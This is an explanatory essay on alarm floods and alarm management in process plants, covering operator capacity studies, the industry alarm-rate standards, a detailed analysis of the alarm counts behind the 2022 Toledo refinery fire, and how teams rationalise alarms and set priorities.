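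Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Operators' situation awareness, meaning their ability to notice what is happening, understand it and anticipate what will happen next, was also significantly worse. The pattern was the same whether targets came quickly or slowly, so the number of missiles seems to have had its own effect. This is probably because operators had to choose among the available missiles for each new target, and comparing more missiles takes longer. If so, extra objects would increase utilisation by raising the handling time $s$, even when the arrival rate $\lambda$ stays the same.

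Air traffic controllers showed a similar decline at about the same number of aircraft, but the range of about 12 to 16 does not apply to everything people supervise. Drone experiments have produced quite different numbers. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones with a good deal of automation and only the drones' condition to monitor. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* also had to analyse sensor data and plan flights. They found three drones relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six.

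Part of that difficulty came from interactions between drones. Three drones form three pairs, six form 15 and 16 form 120. If an operator has to check each pair for conflicts, going from three drones to six means five times as many checks. Grouping the drones into teams helped because operators had fewer things to coordinate. The number of objects is thus a poor measure of load without a description of what the person has to do with each one and how much the objects affect each other.

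Simple estimates of capacity also tend to be too high because they ignore the time needed to notice and understand a problem. Suppose a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. One operator could look after ten in rotation. If the operator also needs two minutes to notice the drone and work out its situation, each drone takes three minutes out of every 12, and one operator can look after only four. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where people only stepped in for exceptions, this kind of delay reduced capacity by 36 per cent.

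### Collapse or gradual decline

None of these experiments clearly shows a collapse in performance, meaning a very large loss from a small increase in load. Uhack's students got much worse when their alarm rate doubled, but a doubling is a large increase. In the missile experiment, performance did not differ significantly between loads of 8 and 12, but it was significantly worse at 16, an increase of only a third from 12. Each group had only 13 or 14 people, however, so the researchers could have missed a modest decline between 8 and 12. A steady decline often produces this pattern of results in a small experiment.

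The professionals' results look more like a gradual slowdown in their work, with a sharper rise in how long alarms wait. Their time per alarm rose by about a third between 15 and 30 alarms, and Strobhar described the increase before 30 as slight. But once utilisation passes 100 per cent, the backlog grows and can make the delay very long, even if the operator is working almost as fast as before.

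A cap on utilisation therefore makes more sense than a cap on the number of alarms or objects, and it should be well below 100 per cent. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance would be significantly worse above 70 per cent. If the professionals' 19 to 26 seconds per alarm are again treated as pure working time, a 70 per cent cap would allow 16 to 22 alarms in ten minutes for someone with no other duties. The figure comes from a missile task and may not hold exactly in a refinery, but it takes account of how long the work takes.

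How much a decline matters depends on which alarms it affects. The professionals put the urgent alarms first and let their performance on the rest decline, which is what they should do if the priorities are right. They could do this because only one alarm in 20 was high priority. On the gas platform that Foord describes, half of the alarms had top priority, so an operator would have had no sensible way to choose which to handle first. A low-priority alarm can also be the first sign of a serious fault, and in a long queue it may go unread until the fault has become urgent.

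Real floods can be far worse than those in these experiments. Reg's alarms arrived at ten times the highest rate Buddaraju tested, so Reg could have answered only about one in ten, however skilled he was. At that rate, the alarm system as a whole has failed, whatever the operator's state.

The experiments also timed responses to individual alarms, but an operator can answer each alarm within 26 seconds and still misunderstand what is wrong with the plant. In a flood, that misunderstanding may be a greater danger than slow responses. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the reactor core partially melted. Hundreds of alarms and warnings overwhelmed the operators in a very short time. Cummings and colleagues describe how the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring some of the information that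 contradicted them.

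## Measuring alarm load at a working console

Investigators of several well-known accidents found that operators had received far more alarms than anyone could read. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. They also took a light on the control panel to mean that the relief valve was closed, when the light showed only that the valve had been instructed to close.

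The Health and Safety Executive's investigation found that two operators at the Milford Haven refinery faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion. If they shared the alarms equally, each had about 125 in ten minutes. An instrument was wrong here too. The control system showed a shut valve as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave.

Evidence also came from Bransby and Jenkinson's 1998 survey of alarm systems in ordinary British chemical plants and power stations. The survey included Reg's story. EEMUA published its guidelines, EEMUA 191, the following year. A pre-2024 edition, *Alarm systems*, has an appendix on the costs of poor alarm performance that covers Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and the British survey. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), drops Three Mile Island from its accident summaries and adds a September 2022 fire at the BP-Husky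 refinery near Toledo, Ohio.

The Toledo fire is especially useful for judging measures of alarm load because the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, published alarm counts for the day of the fire and the months before it. With these counts, from the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), we can check what the usual measures would have shown before the fire.

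### The published limits

Most plants that measure alarm load compare it with limits from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 or IEC 62682, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

| Measure | Limit | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in steady running | About one alarm in ten minutes | All three |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under about 1% | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
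| Time in flood | Under about 1% | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Ten | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Rate after an upset | Under 10 alarms in ten minutes is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and over 100 is excessive | EEMUA 191 |

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 set much the same limits, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because much the same people wrote both standards. Two co-chairs of ISA's alarm committee led the work on IEC 62682, which came out in 2014, and the committee then used it as the starting point for the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, as ISA explains.

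The steady limit of one alarm in ten minutes allows far more time per alarm than the flood threshold does. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator is expected to take about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover before the next one arrives. If all ten minutes were work, utilisation at the steady limit would be 100 per cent, but the operator can do other things while waiting, for example, for a temperature to fall. On this account, someone who answers ten alarms in ten minutes cannot be following each one through to recovery.

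EEMUA's upset limits are the only ones in the table that describe how severe a flood is. Above 100 alarms in ten minutes, EEMUA considers the operator very likely to abandon the alarm system. By that standard, alarms were coming too fast to help either operator at Milford Haven.

These upset limits predate the 2024 edition. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the new edition has a different structure, terminology that matches the latest standards, and new material on remote sites. Chapter 7 now covers performance measures, and section 6.5.1, where the CSB directs readers for the upset limits, now covers shelving.

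The 2016 edition of ISA's standard, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, still appears to be the latest, although ISA's committee had begun a third revision by the end of 2022. For plants in Britain, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the 2015 European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

### From an alarm log to a number

A control system records each alarm with the time it sounded. To measure the load, an engineer sorts this log by console and counts the new alarms in each ten-minute period. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, a one-page reference on alarm measures, warns that the count should include only new alarms presented to the operator being measured. The load would look too high if the engineer included alarms that went to another console, or treated a console as one person's work when two people share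 it.

The count also depends on how the engineer divides up the time. Suppose 18 alarms arrive in two minutes, nine just before ten o'clock and nine just after. If the counting periods start on the hour, each contains nine alarms and neither counts as a flood. A ten-minute window that moves forward a minute at a time would at some point contain all 18.

The share of periods with more than ten alarms and the share of time spent in flood both have a limit of about 1 per cent, but they can give very different results. This is because a flood, once it has begun, lasts until the rate drops below five alarms per period. If five successive periods have 12, 8, 7, 6 and 4 alarms, only one of them, or 20 per cent, has more than ten. But the flood lasts through the first four, or 80 per cent of the time. A plant could therefore keep the first measure below 1 per cent while spending much more than 1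 per cent of its time in flood.

Neither measure includes stale alarms, which stay on for a day or more. A stale alarm adds to the alarm rate only once, when it first sounds, but it stays in the alarm list. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, ISA and IEC recommend fewer than five stale alarms at a time, and EEMUA recommends fewer than ten.

Shelving an alarm lowers the measured alarm rate without improving anything in the plant. An operator may be right to shelve a chattering alarm, but shelving can also hide a warning that matters. Reports should therefore give the number of shelved alarms next to the alarm rate.

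A long-run average can meet the target exactly and still hide a flood. An operator who gets 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day averages one every ten minutes. Chemical Engineering gives the example of a console that averages 16.5 alarms an hour, just under a plant's action limit of 18. A timeline of the same data shows long periods of unacceptable performance. Chemical Engineering recommends calculating separate rates for normal operation and for floods.

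### How the Toledo fire happened

The fire followed almost 24 hours of connected failures at the refinery, which BP was running at the time. On the evening of 19 September 2022, an operator partly closed the water outlet of a drum at the top of a crude oil distillation tower, in order to send more water to another unit. The drum separated water from naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, and its water level began to rise.

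The refinery had recently fitted the drum with a new level instrument. It read 69 per cent when water started spilling into the naphtha outlet, whereas the old one would have read 100 per cent, and nobody had told the operators. The reading levelled off at 69 per cent shortly before midnight, which probably looked harmless, while water flowed into the naphtha and on to other units.

The water raised the pressure downstream. Shortly after 7 a.m. two relief valves opened, and vibration from one broke a small drain line. The leaked naphtha didn't ignite. Staff shut down the naphtha treatment unit and bypassed the coker gas plant, but kept the crude tower running. The alarm flood began at about this time. The tower was unstable for much of the day, and its pressure went too high 11 times before the day shift ended.

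At 4:56 p.m. the incoming night shift removed all the light crude oil from the tower's feed. This upset the tower again and sent too much liquid into the drum at the top. At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to lower the level, which sent naphtha to a tower in the gas plant. That tower was handling only vapour, and the previous shift had closed its bottom outlet. It filled with naphtha, which overflowed through the bypass pipe into the fuel gas mix drum, a vessel that normally holds only gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. As the tower filled, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms.

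The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., colour-coded as high priority. A board operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second, more serious level alarm. (The CSB puts the call at 6:16 elsewhere.) The console had 55 alarms in those seven minutes, including those from the mix drum. Working at the pace of Buddaraju's professionals, an operator would have needed 17 to 24 minutes for 55 alarms.

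The board operator told the workers to drain the drum as fast as they could. They opened lines to the sewer and the flare system, but naphtha was still flowing in. Two of them, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, then removed a cover from a valve on the side of the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. They may have thought it was a water and amine solution, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024). The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m., probably at a nearby furnace, and both men died. At 7:04 a board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve that had been open since 5:41.

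### What the operators heard

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. During the night shift, before the fire, it recorded between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes, which at the peak was about one every two seconds.

The CSB compares these counts with limits for a single person because one board operator normally staffed the position. It also refers to several board operators during the upset, so the load per person may have been lower. This hardly matters at the peak, since two people sharing 281 alarms would still have had about 140 each. One board operator told investigators that he remembered "feeling very overwhelmed" as alarms kept coming in.

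Many of the alarms were repeats. From 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and the six busiest sources produced 47 per cent of the alarms. The CSB concluded that standard techniques for reducing repeats would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The counts support the first conclusion better than the second. Without the six busiest sources, about 404 alarms would have remained, or 54 every ten minutes. Even if every source had sounded only once, the operators would have had 27 every ten minutes. That is close to the most that Buddaraju's professionals could handle with no other work, and these operators were also trying to control an unstable tower.

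The alarm that sounded most often was also one of the most informative. It signaled high flow from the coker gas plant to the mix drum, and it sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30 p.m. The pipe normally carried only gas, so an operator with time to think about the alarm might have worked out where the liquid in the drum was coming from. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The alarm repeated so often that a simple count of nuisance alarms would probably have ranked it first.

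Another important alarm never reached the console. At 6:39 p.m., seven minutes before ignition, a gas detector near the drum measured enough flammable vapour for the air to burn. A horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room. The detector's reading was still on the console for anyone who looked for it. Disabling the alarm slightly lowered the alarm rate, so someone judging the console by its rate alone would have counted this fault as an improvement.

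### Why monthly figures gave little warning

The refinery already tracked its alarm performance, with measures close to those in ISA-18.2. The CSB's figures for 2022 are:

| Period | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| February | 5.65 | 0.30% |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% |
| April (shutdown began) | 7.20 | 1.10% |
| May (shut down) | 2.72 | 0.60% |
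| June (shut down) | 2.44 | 0.53% |
| July (start-up) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| August (start-up) | 15.39 | 3.94% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September | 254.50 | 68.75% |

The CSB describes all of these months except July and August as within ISA's targets, which is a little generous. March and April were also slightly above 1 per cent, although the target is only approximate, and the refinery was shut down in May and June. January and February were the only months when it was running normally and clearly met the target. Still, nobody would have expected a flood of nearly 12 hours from the figures for the first half of the year.

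A target of 1 per cent of time in flood still allows long floods. ISA-18.2 bases its measures on at least 30 days of data, and 1 per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours. Operators may cope if those hours are made up of short floods spread over many shifts, but if they all fall on one shift, one operator can be overloaded for almost all of it while the plant meets its target for the month. The IChemE Safety Centre's middle grade, "sub-optimal", extends to 2.5 per cent, or 18 hours.

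Averaging also makes an extreme day look mild. The 68.75 per cent on 20 September represents 99 of the day's 144 ten-minute periods. Suppose that the other 29 days of September had been like an average day in January. The results for the month would then have been:

| Measure | 20 September alone | The whole month |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per hour | 254.5 | 13.2 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | 68.75% | 2.5% |
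| Most alarms in ten minutes | At least 281 | At least 281 |
| Longest flood | About 9 hours 20 minutes | About 9 hours 20 minutes |

On the first two measures, the month of the fatal fire would have looked better than August and stayed under the action limit of 18 alarms an hour in Chemical Engineering's example. The daily figures also include alarms from after the fire, so the flood that preceded it would have affected the monthly results even less. The peak and the longest flood would have stood out, because adding 29 quiet days doesn't reduce either one.

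A flood ends when fewer than five alarms arrive in ten minutes. After about 7 a.m., only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. One had five, too many to end a flood. The other, at 4:20 p.m., had three. By this rule, the longest flood lasted more than nine hours. After a ten-minute break, another began and was still going on when the vapour ignited.

Monitoring did give some warning. In July, 13 per cent of ten-minute periods were above the limit, or about 98 hours in total. BP's own guidance put this in the worst of three grades, "challenging", which called for weekly reviews and an action plan. The CSB did not determine whether the refinery had followed the guidance over the long term. But July was a start-up month, when high alarm rates are common, and the August figure was much better, so a manager could easily have concluded that the problem was going away.

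### Limits for a single flood

ISA-18.2 recommends that plants analyse the number of floods, the duration of each, the number of alarms in each and the peak alarm rate. It gives no targets for these, so a plant can collect the figures without having to judge any flood unacceptable. In June 2024 the CSB asked ISA to add targets, including, at a minimum, one for the peak rate that would require plants to make improvements when they exceed it.

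ISA told the board that it intended to do so and supplied a plan and timetable. On 13 May 2025 the board voted to class the response as acceptable and keep the recommendation open, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, which covers reports as late as September 2026, lists no newer decision on the recommendation, but the page includes only recent votes.

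The refinery has moved faster. Its new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, issued a revised alarm policy in June 2023, but it still judged floods by the percentage of each month they took up. After the CSB objected, the company added EEMUA's guidance on upsets and began to measure floods daily as well as monthly. It also started to log every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and its process control team reviews each entry. The company reported that rationalisation had greatly improved the alarm performance of the console involved in the fire. The CSB accepted these changes in December 2024, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*.

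There are several possible limits on the peak rate. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group that publishes guidelines on alarm systems, recommends that plants assess the impact of any peak above 50 alarms in ten minutes. BP used the same threshold for its worst grade, while EEMUA sets the threshold for an excessive rate at 100. The rate at Toledo was above 50 for a total of four hours before the fire, so it exceeded both the consortium's limit and BP's.

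A plant that limits the peak number of alarms in ten minutes should also limit how long a flood lasts. Suppose an operator needs a minute for each alarm and receives 12 every ten minutes for six hours. The peak never exceeds 12, but the operator finishes only ten in each period and falls two further behind, so 72 alarms are waiting at the end. A burst of 60 alarms with nothing after it would break a limit of 50, but the same operator would clear it in an hour.

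The best available way to estimate the alarm load of a future upset is probably to study a bad one from the past. An engineer can use the log of the worst flood in the last few years to count the alarms and distinct sources and measure the longest stretch without a break. The operators who were on duty can add details missing from the log, such as which alarms they ignored and what else they were doing. The IChemE Safety Centre likewise accepts surveys and interviews as ways to monitor an alarm system.

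### What accidents can prove about alarm floods

Toledo shows that floods of this size occur, and that operators can miss what is happening during one even when the console shows evidence of it. It is much harder to show how much the flood was to blame.

The CSB says only that operators with fewer alarms "might have" identified the overflow and stopped it. It names the alarm system as one of five contributing factors, along with the lack of effective safeguards against overflow, the failure to shut the tower down, weak procedures for abnormal situations, and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The refinery had identified an automatic control that would have closed the naphtha valve when the level got too high, but had not installed it. It also had no written procedure for a high level in the mix drum, and no simulator on which operators could practise controlling the crude tower.

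The alarm flood probably did more harm by leaving the operators no time to work out why the drum was filling than by delaying their response to one alarm. That delay, from 6:10 to 6:17, is the clearest sign of overload. The board operator then sent workers to drain the drum, because nobody in the control room knew that naphtha was still pouring into it. An operator who responded at once with the same understanding would have sent them seven minutes earlier, which might have helped because the drum would have held less liquid. But the valve stayed open for 83 minutes, and closing it would have stopped the flow.

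The missing safeguards look even more important because naphtha had already overflowed into the same drum by the same bypass in 2019. Workers drained it to the flare system and the sewer, and no vapour cloud formed. After investigating, the company made changes that dealt with a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant, but it took no long-term action on the overflow. Equipment could have prevented another overflow, but operators in 2022 were still relying on their own attention to do so.

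Floods and accidents also share causes. A plant that is badly out of control is dangerous and produces many alarms, so accidents would tend to follow floods even if the alarms did no harm. To measure the harm done by the alarms themselves, someone would have to compare similar upsets with different alarm rates. Experiments can do this because the researchers choose the rate, but the professionals in Buddaraju's experiment never faced more than 30 alarms in ten minutes.

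The number of floods that end safely is also mostly unknown. Chemical Engineering describes peaks of more than 250 alarms in ten minutes as common in poorly performing systems, so Toledo's 281 was unusual only for its outcome. In July and August, Toledo's ten-minute periods above the limit added up to about 127 hours, without a comparable fire. Investigators rarely study floods that end safely, so accident reports can't be used to estimate the chance that a flood of a given size will end badly. The refinery's new tracker could help, because it adds an entry whenever a console exceeds the set number, whether or not anything goes wrong afterwards.

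## Deciding which signals deserve an alarm

The Toledo refinery rationalised its alarms after the fire. In rationalisation, a team reviews the configured alarms one at a time, decides whether each should exist, and sets the limit, priority and response for those it keeps. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a guide from a control-system supplier, recommends including two operators from different shifts and a facilitator who has no responsibility for the part of the plant under review.

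Most guides follow a similar order. The team first asks what will happen if nobody responds to the alarm, what the operator can do about it, and how much time the operator has. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* treats these as "knock-out" criteria, because one bad answer is enough to reject an alarm. If the alarm passes, the team sets its limit and priority and writes down the reasons.

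### Two proposed alarms on one tank

Suppose a tank collects waste solvent. A pump starts automatically when the tank is 70 per cent full and stops when the level falls to 30 per cent. If the pump fails, the level rises by up to one percentage point a minute until the tank overflows. An engineer has proposed one alarm for when the pump starts and another for when the level gets too high.

The team should reject the pump alarm. A pump that starts at 70 per cent is working as intended, so the operator has nothing to do and can ignore it without harm. Sands, an alarm specialist interviewed in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms*, remembers alarms like this from when he joined DuPont. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alarm Management Guidance* (2014) would let the control system show the pump's status as an advisory, which generally makes no noise and needs no immediate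 action.

If no one responds to the high-level alarm, solvent spills and the company has to notify the environmental agency. Rockwell Automation and Emerson both tell teams to count only direct consequences like these and to leave out any that depend on further failures. Under that rule, the team would leave out the possibility that the spill catches fire, the sprinklers fail and people die, even if someone on the team raises it.

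The operator can close the tank's inlet valve from the console, so the alarm also passes the test for an action. Emerson would not count acknowledging the alarm, watching the control system work or writing in a logbook as actions, since none of these affects the problem. LANL also rules out "call someone" as a response. But in a set of slides, BP recommends telling a field operator to investigate a blocked gas detector. BP's approach seems better for a blocked detector, because someone has to go and clear it, and until then it might miss a gas leak. LANL's rule makes more sense for messages that a computer could send straight to a technician.

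The time available depends on the limit. Suppose the operator needs eight minutes to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act, and the valve takes another two minutes to close. The limit $L$ then has to satisfy

$$L_{\text{normal}} < L \le L_{\text{overflow}} - rt,$$

where $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the highest level in normal running, $r$ is the fastest rate at which the level rises, and $t$ is the total time needed. If the level normally peaks at 75 per cent before the pump brings it down, the limit must be above 75 and no higher than 100 − 1 × 10 = 90. The team chooses 80. That leaves 20 minutes before the tank overflows, and the operator has 18 of them in which to act.

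If the level could rise three points a minute, no alarm limit would work, because it would have to be above 75 and no higher than 70. The tank would then need an automatic shut-off. As rules of thumb, LANL recommends an interlock if the operator would have less than five minutes to respond, and routine checks instead of an alarm if the condition takes more than 30 minutes to develop. The second rule works only if the operator is still making routine checks, which may not be true during an upset elsewhere in the plant.

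Finally, the team records the likely causes, the consequence, the response, the time available and a way to confirm that the alarm is real. For the tank, the operator could compare the level with the flows in and out, because an instrument can read too high or too low. The new instrument on the Toledo drum levelled off at 69 per cent, so a high-level alarm set at 80 per cent could never have sounded.

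### Assigning a priority

Teams usually take the priority from a grid that combines how bad the consequence is with how soon the operator must act. The NIH bulletin describes this as the most common method of rationalisation. Rockwell Automation gives the following example:

| Time to respond | Minor consequence | Major consequence | Severe consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 minutes | Medium | Medium | High |
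| 5 to 15 minutes | Medium | High | Highest |
| Under 5 minutes | High | Highest | Redesign |

A spill that the company must report counts as major, and the operator has 18 minutes to respond, so the tank alarm gets medium priority. If the team had set the limit at 90 per cent, the operator would have had only eight minutes and the alarm would have been high priority. A lower limit makes the alarm less urgent, but it is closer to the tank's normal operating level, so the alarm is more likely to sound when nothing is wrong.

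The grid allows some alarms that need a response in under five minutes, while LANL would replace them with interlocks. LANL's rule is safer for anyone who may be busy with something else. At 80 per cent utilisation, an alarm that takes 20 seconds to handle takes an average of 100 seconds to complete, including the wait, and many take much longer.

EEMUA, ISA and IEC recommend that about 80 per cent of the alarms an operator receives should be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. At the steady limit of one alarm every ten minutes, that is 115 low, 22 medium and 7 high-priority alarms a day. An operator can take each of 7 high-priority alarms seriously, but there would be 72 if half of all alarms were high priority, as on Foord's gas platform.

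The benefit is larger during an upset. Suppose 20 alarms arrive at once, each takes 20 seconds to handle, and the operator answers the high-priority ones first. With the recommended split, one alarm is high priority, and the operator finishes it in 20 seconds. If ten are high priority, the operator finishes the last of them after 200 seconds. Raising an alarm's priority therefore makes every other high-priority alarm wait longer on average.

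The split is a check on the results of a review. Treating it as a quota would be a mistake, because a team could reach 5 per cent by downgrading dangerous alarms, which would make the plant less safe. The IChemE Safety Centre concludes that if a plant has too many high-priority alarms, either the priorities are wrong or the plant itself is grossly unsafe. It recommends a full review, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can make things worse.

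### What each added signal costs

Adding one alarm creates very little work if it sounds falsely only once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, and takes 20 seconds to dismiss. But 10,000 such alarms produce ten false alarms an hour. These alone exceed the steady limit of one every ten minutes, or six an hour, by two-thirds.

If $N$ signals each alarm falsely $q$ times an hour, they produce $Nq$ false alarms an hour. To keep 10,000 signals down to three false alarms an hour, half the allowance, each signal could alarm falsely only once in about 3,300 hours, or four and a half months. A plant that doubles its number of alarms must therefore halve the false alarm rate of each one to keep the total the same.

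Dismissing ten false alarms an hour at 20 seconds each takes less than 6 per cent of the operator's time. The greater cost is that they make a true alarm harder to recognise. The share of alarms that are true is

$$p = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f},$$

where $b$ is the share of checks in which the dangerous event is present, $h$ is the share of those events that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of safe checks that set off a false alarm.

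Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of events and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe checks, and the event is present in one check in 1,000. In 100,000 checks there are 100 events, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low proportion of true alarms.

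Catching every event would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent of safe checks would raise it to about 50 per cent. When events are rare, engineers therefore gain far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few events.

Requiring two detectors to agree before an alarm sounds can reduce false alarms. If their errors are independent, the pair catches about 98 per cent of events and gives a false alarm in only 0.01 per cent of safe checks, so about 91 per cent of alarms are true. The pair misses roughly one more event in every 100 than a single detector does. Real detectors often share causes of error, though. Fog or dirt could affect two gas detectors side by side, and the gain would then be much smaller.

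### How people respond to unreliable alarms

An operator who learns that most alarms are false may stop responding to them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of the people they tested matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If they expected 30 per cent to be true, they answered about 30 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent answered either every alarm or none.

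Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell the true alarms from the false ones. Someone who answers a random 30 per cent of alarms misses 70 per cent of the real emergencies and still wastes time on false alarms. Suppose that responding to a true alarm prevents harm $M$ and that any response costs $c$. It is then worth responding to every alarm if

$$pM > c$$

and to none if $pM$ is less than $c$. With the detector that is right 9 per cent of the time, an operator should answer every alarm as long as the harm prevented is more than about 11 times the cost of a response. A minute spent checking for a possible gas leak easily passes that test, at least on a quiet shift. In a flood, $c$ is much higher because each response delays another one, and ignoring some types of alarm may be reasonable.

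Matching also makes more sense if people choose which alarms to answer. An operator who checks related readings and then responds to the most plausible 30 per cent of alarms could catch most of the true ones. Rationalisation teams therefore have a good reason to record how to confirm each alarm.

Missed events, as well as false alarms, can make people lose trust in a warning system. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, responding when a warning sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and missed events to weaken reliance, but the paper is a conceptual analysis, not an experiment.

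Reliance lets an operator leave a variable unchecked until its alarm sounds. Moving a limit further from normal running to reduce false alarms may therefore increase compliance but reduce reliance. The operator would hear fewer alarms but might have to check the variable more often.

The cry-wolf effect can be tested in real work in air traffic control, where controllers receive a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks for 497 alerts at five American facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft actually came too close.

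Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false. If controllers had learned to ignore alerts, controllers at facilities with more false alerts should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later. Wickens and colleagues found neither pattern, and these facilities did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

The result is strong evidence that people don't automatically ignore a system with many false alarms. It's weaker evidence that false alarms are harmless, because it comes from only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways, such as traffic or training. The controllers also often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they had already seen the conflict on the radar display, so in Meyer's terms they weren't relying on the alert. A refinery operator monitoring thousands of variables often has no independent view like the radar display,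 and would probably be more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

The share of air traffic alerts counted as bad depends heavily on the system and the definition. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at en route facilities were nuisances. They based this on how long alerts lasted, how often controllers responded and when. By this measure, an alert could correctly predict a conflict and still be a nuisance if the controller had already dealt with the conflict, which may explain why the 62 per cent figure is higher than 47 per cent.

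In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), expert reviewers judged that 313 of the 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months were false. At about one alert a day, the system would easily meet limits on alarm rates, but a controller there would see a true alert only about twice a year. The alarm rate measures only how busy alarms keep an operator, so a plant also has to know how many of its alarms are true.

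### How rationalisation goes wrong

Alarm priorities tend to be set too high. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, an undergraduate dissertation that analysed company alarm data, found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit. If that limit is 5 per cent, 25 to 30 per cent of alarms were high priority. Emerson attributes much of this inflation to chains of "what if" questions. A team that imagines enough further failures can link almost any alarm to a death. In the tank example, imagining that the spill ignites and the sprinklers fail would raise the consequence from major to severe and the priority from medium to high.

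The number of alarms also tends to grow. Until the 1970s, each alarm needed space on a panel and engineers had to justify its cost, according to ABB's *Alarm Management – A Practical Guide* (2021). Now an engineer can add one with a click. LANL notes that plants often add more during commissioning, start-up and operation. Adding an alarm is also a quick way to show that something has been done after an accident, and Rockwell Automation lists incident investigations among the sources of new alarms.

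Adding an alarm also makes a plant seem safer, because engineers who calculate its risk often assume that an operator will fail to respond to an alarm only one time in ten. Under this assumption, each new alarm appears to cut the risk tenfold, although it may leave the operator less time for the others. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, objects that engineers assume this without any real justification.

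Removing alarms is slow. Emerson estimates that a traditional review of one typical unit can occupy two operators, a supervisor and two engineers for up to eight weeks, and other specialists for about half that time. Emerson sells a faster method, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but any review of thousands of alarms will take a lot of work. Reviewers may also be reluctant to delete an alarm when nobody remembers why it exists. The IChemE Safety Centre reports that existing plants often have no clear record of such decisions, so a written reason for each alarm is useful long after the review.

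Teams can avoid some of this work by starting with the "bad actors", the few alarms that sound most often. According to Rockwell Automation, these nuisance alarms can account for as much as 80 per cent of the load. But an alarm that sounds often can still be useful, as the high-flow alarm at Toledo showed. Engineers should stop such an alarm from repeating rather than delete it.

Operators can disagree about which alarms are useful, so asking them doesn't settle which signals deserve one either. In Atkinson's study, experienced operators each ran one of two scripted upsets on a simulator and sorted each alarm into one of five categories, from needing action to being a nuisance. All 13 who ran the first upset agreed that one particular alarm needed action. For another alarm, two thought it needed action, three thought it needed a check, three thought it only needed noting, and five thought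 it was of little use.

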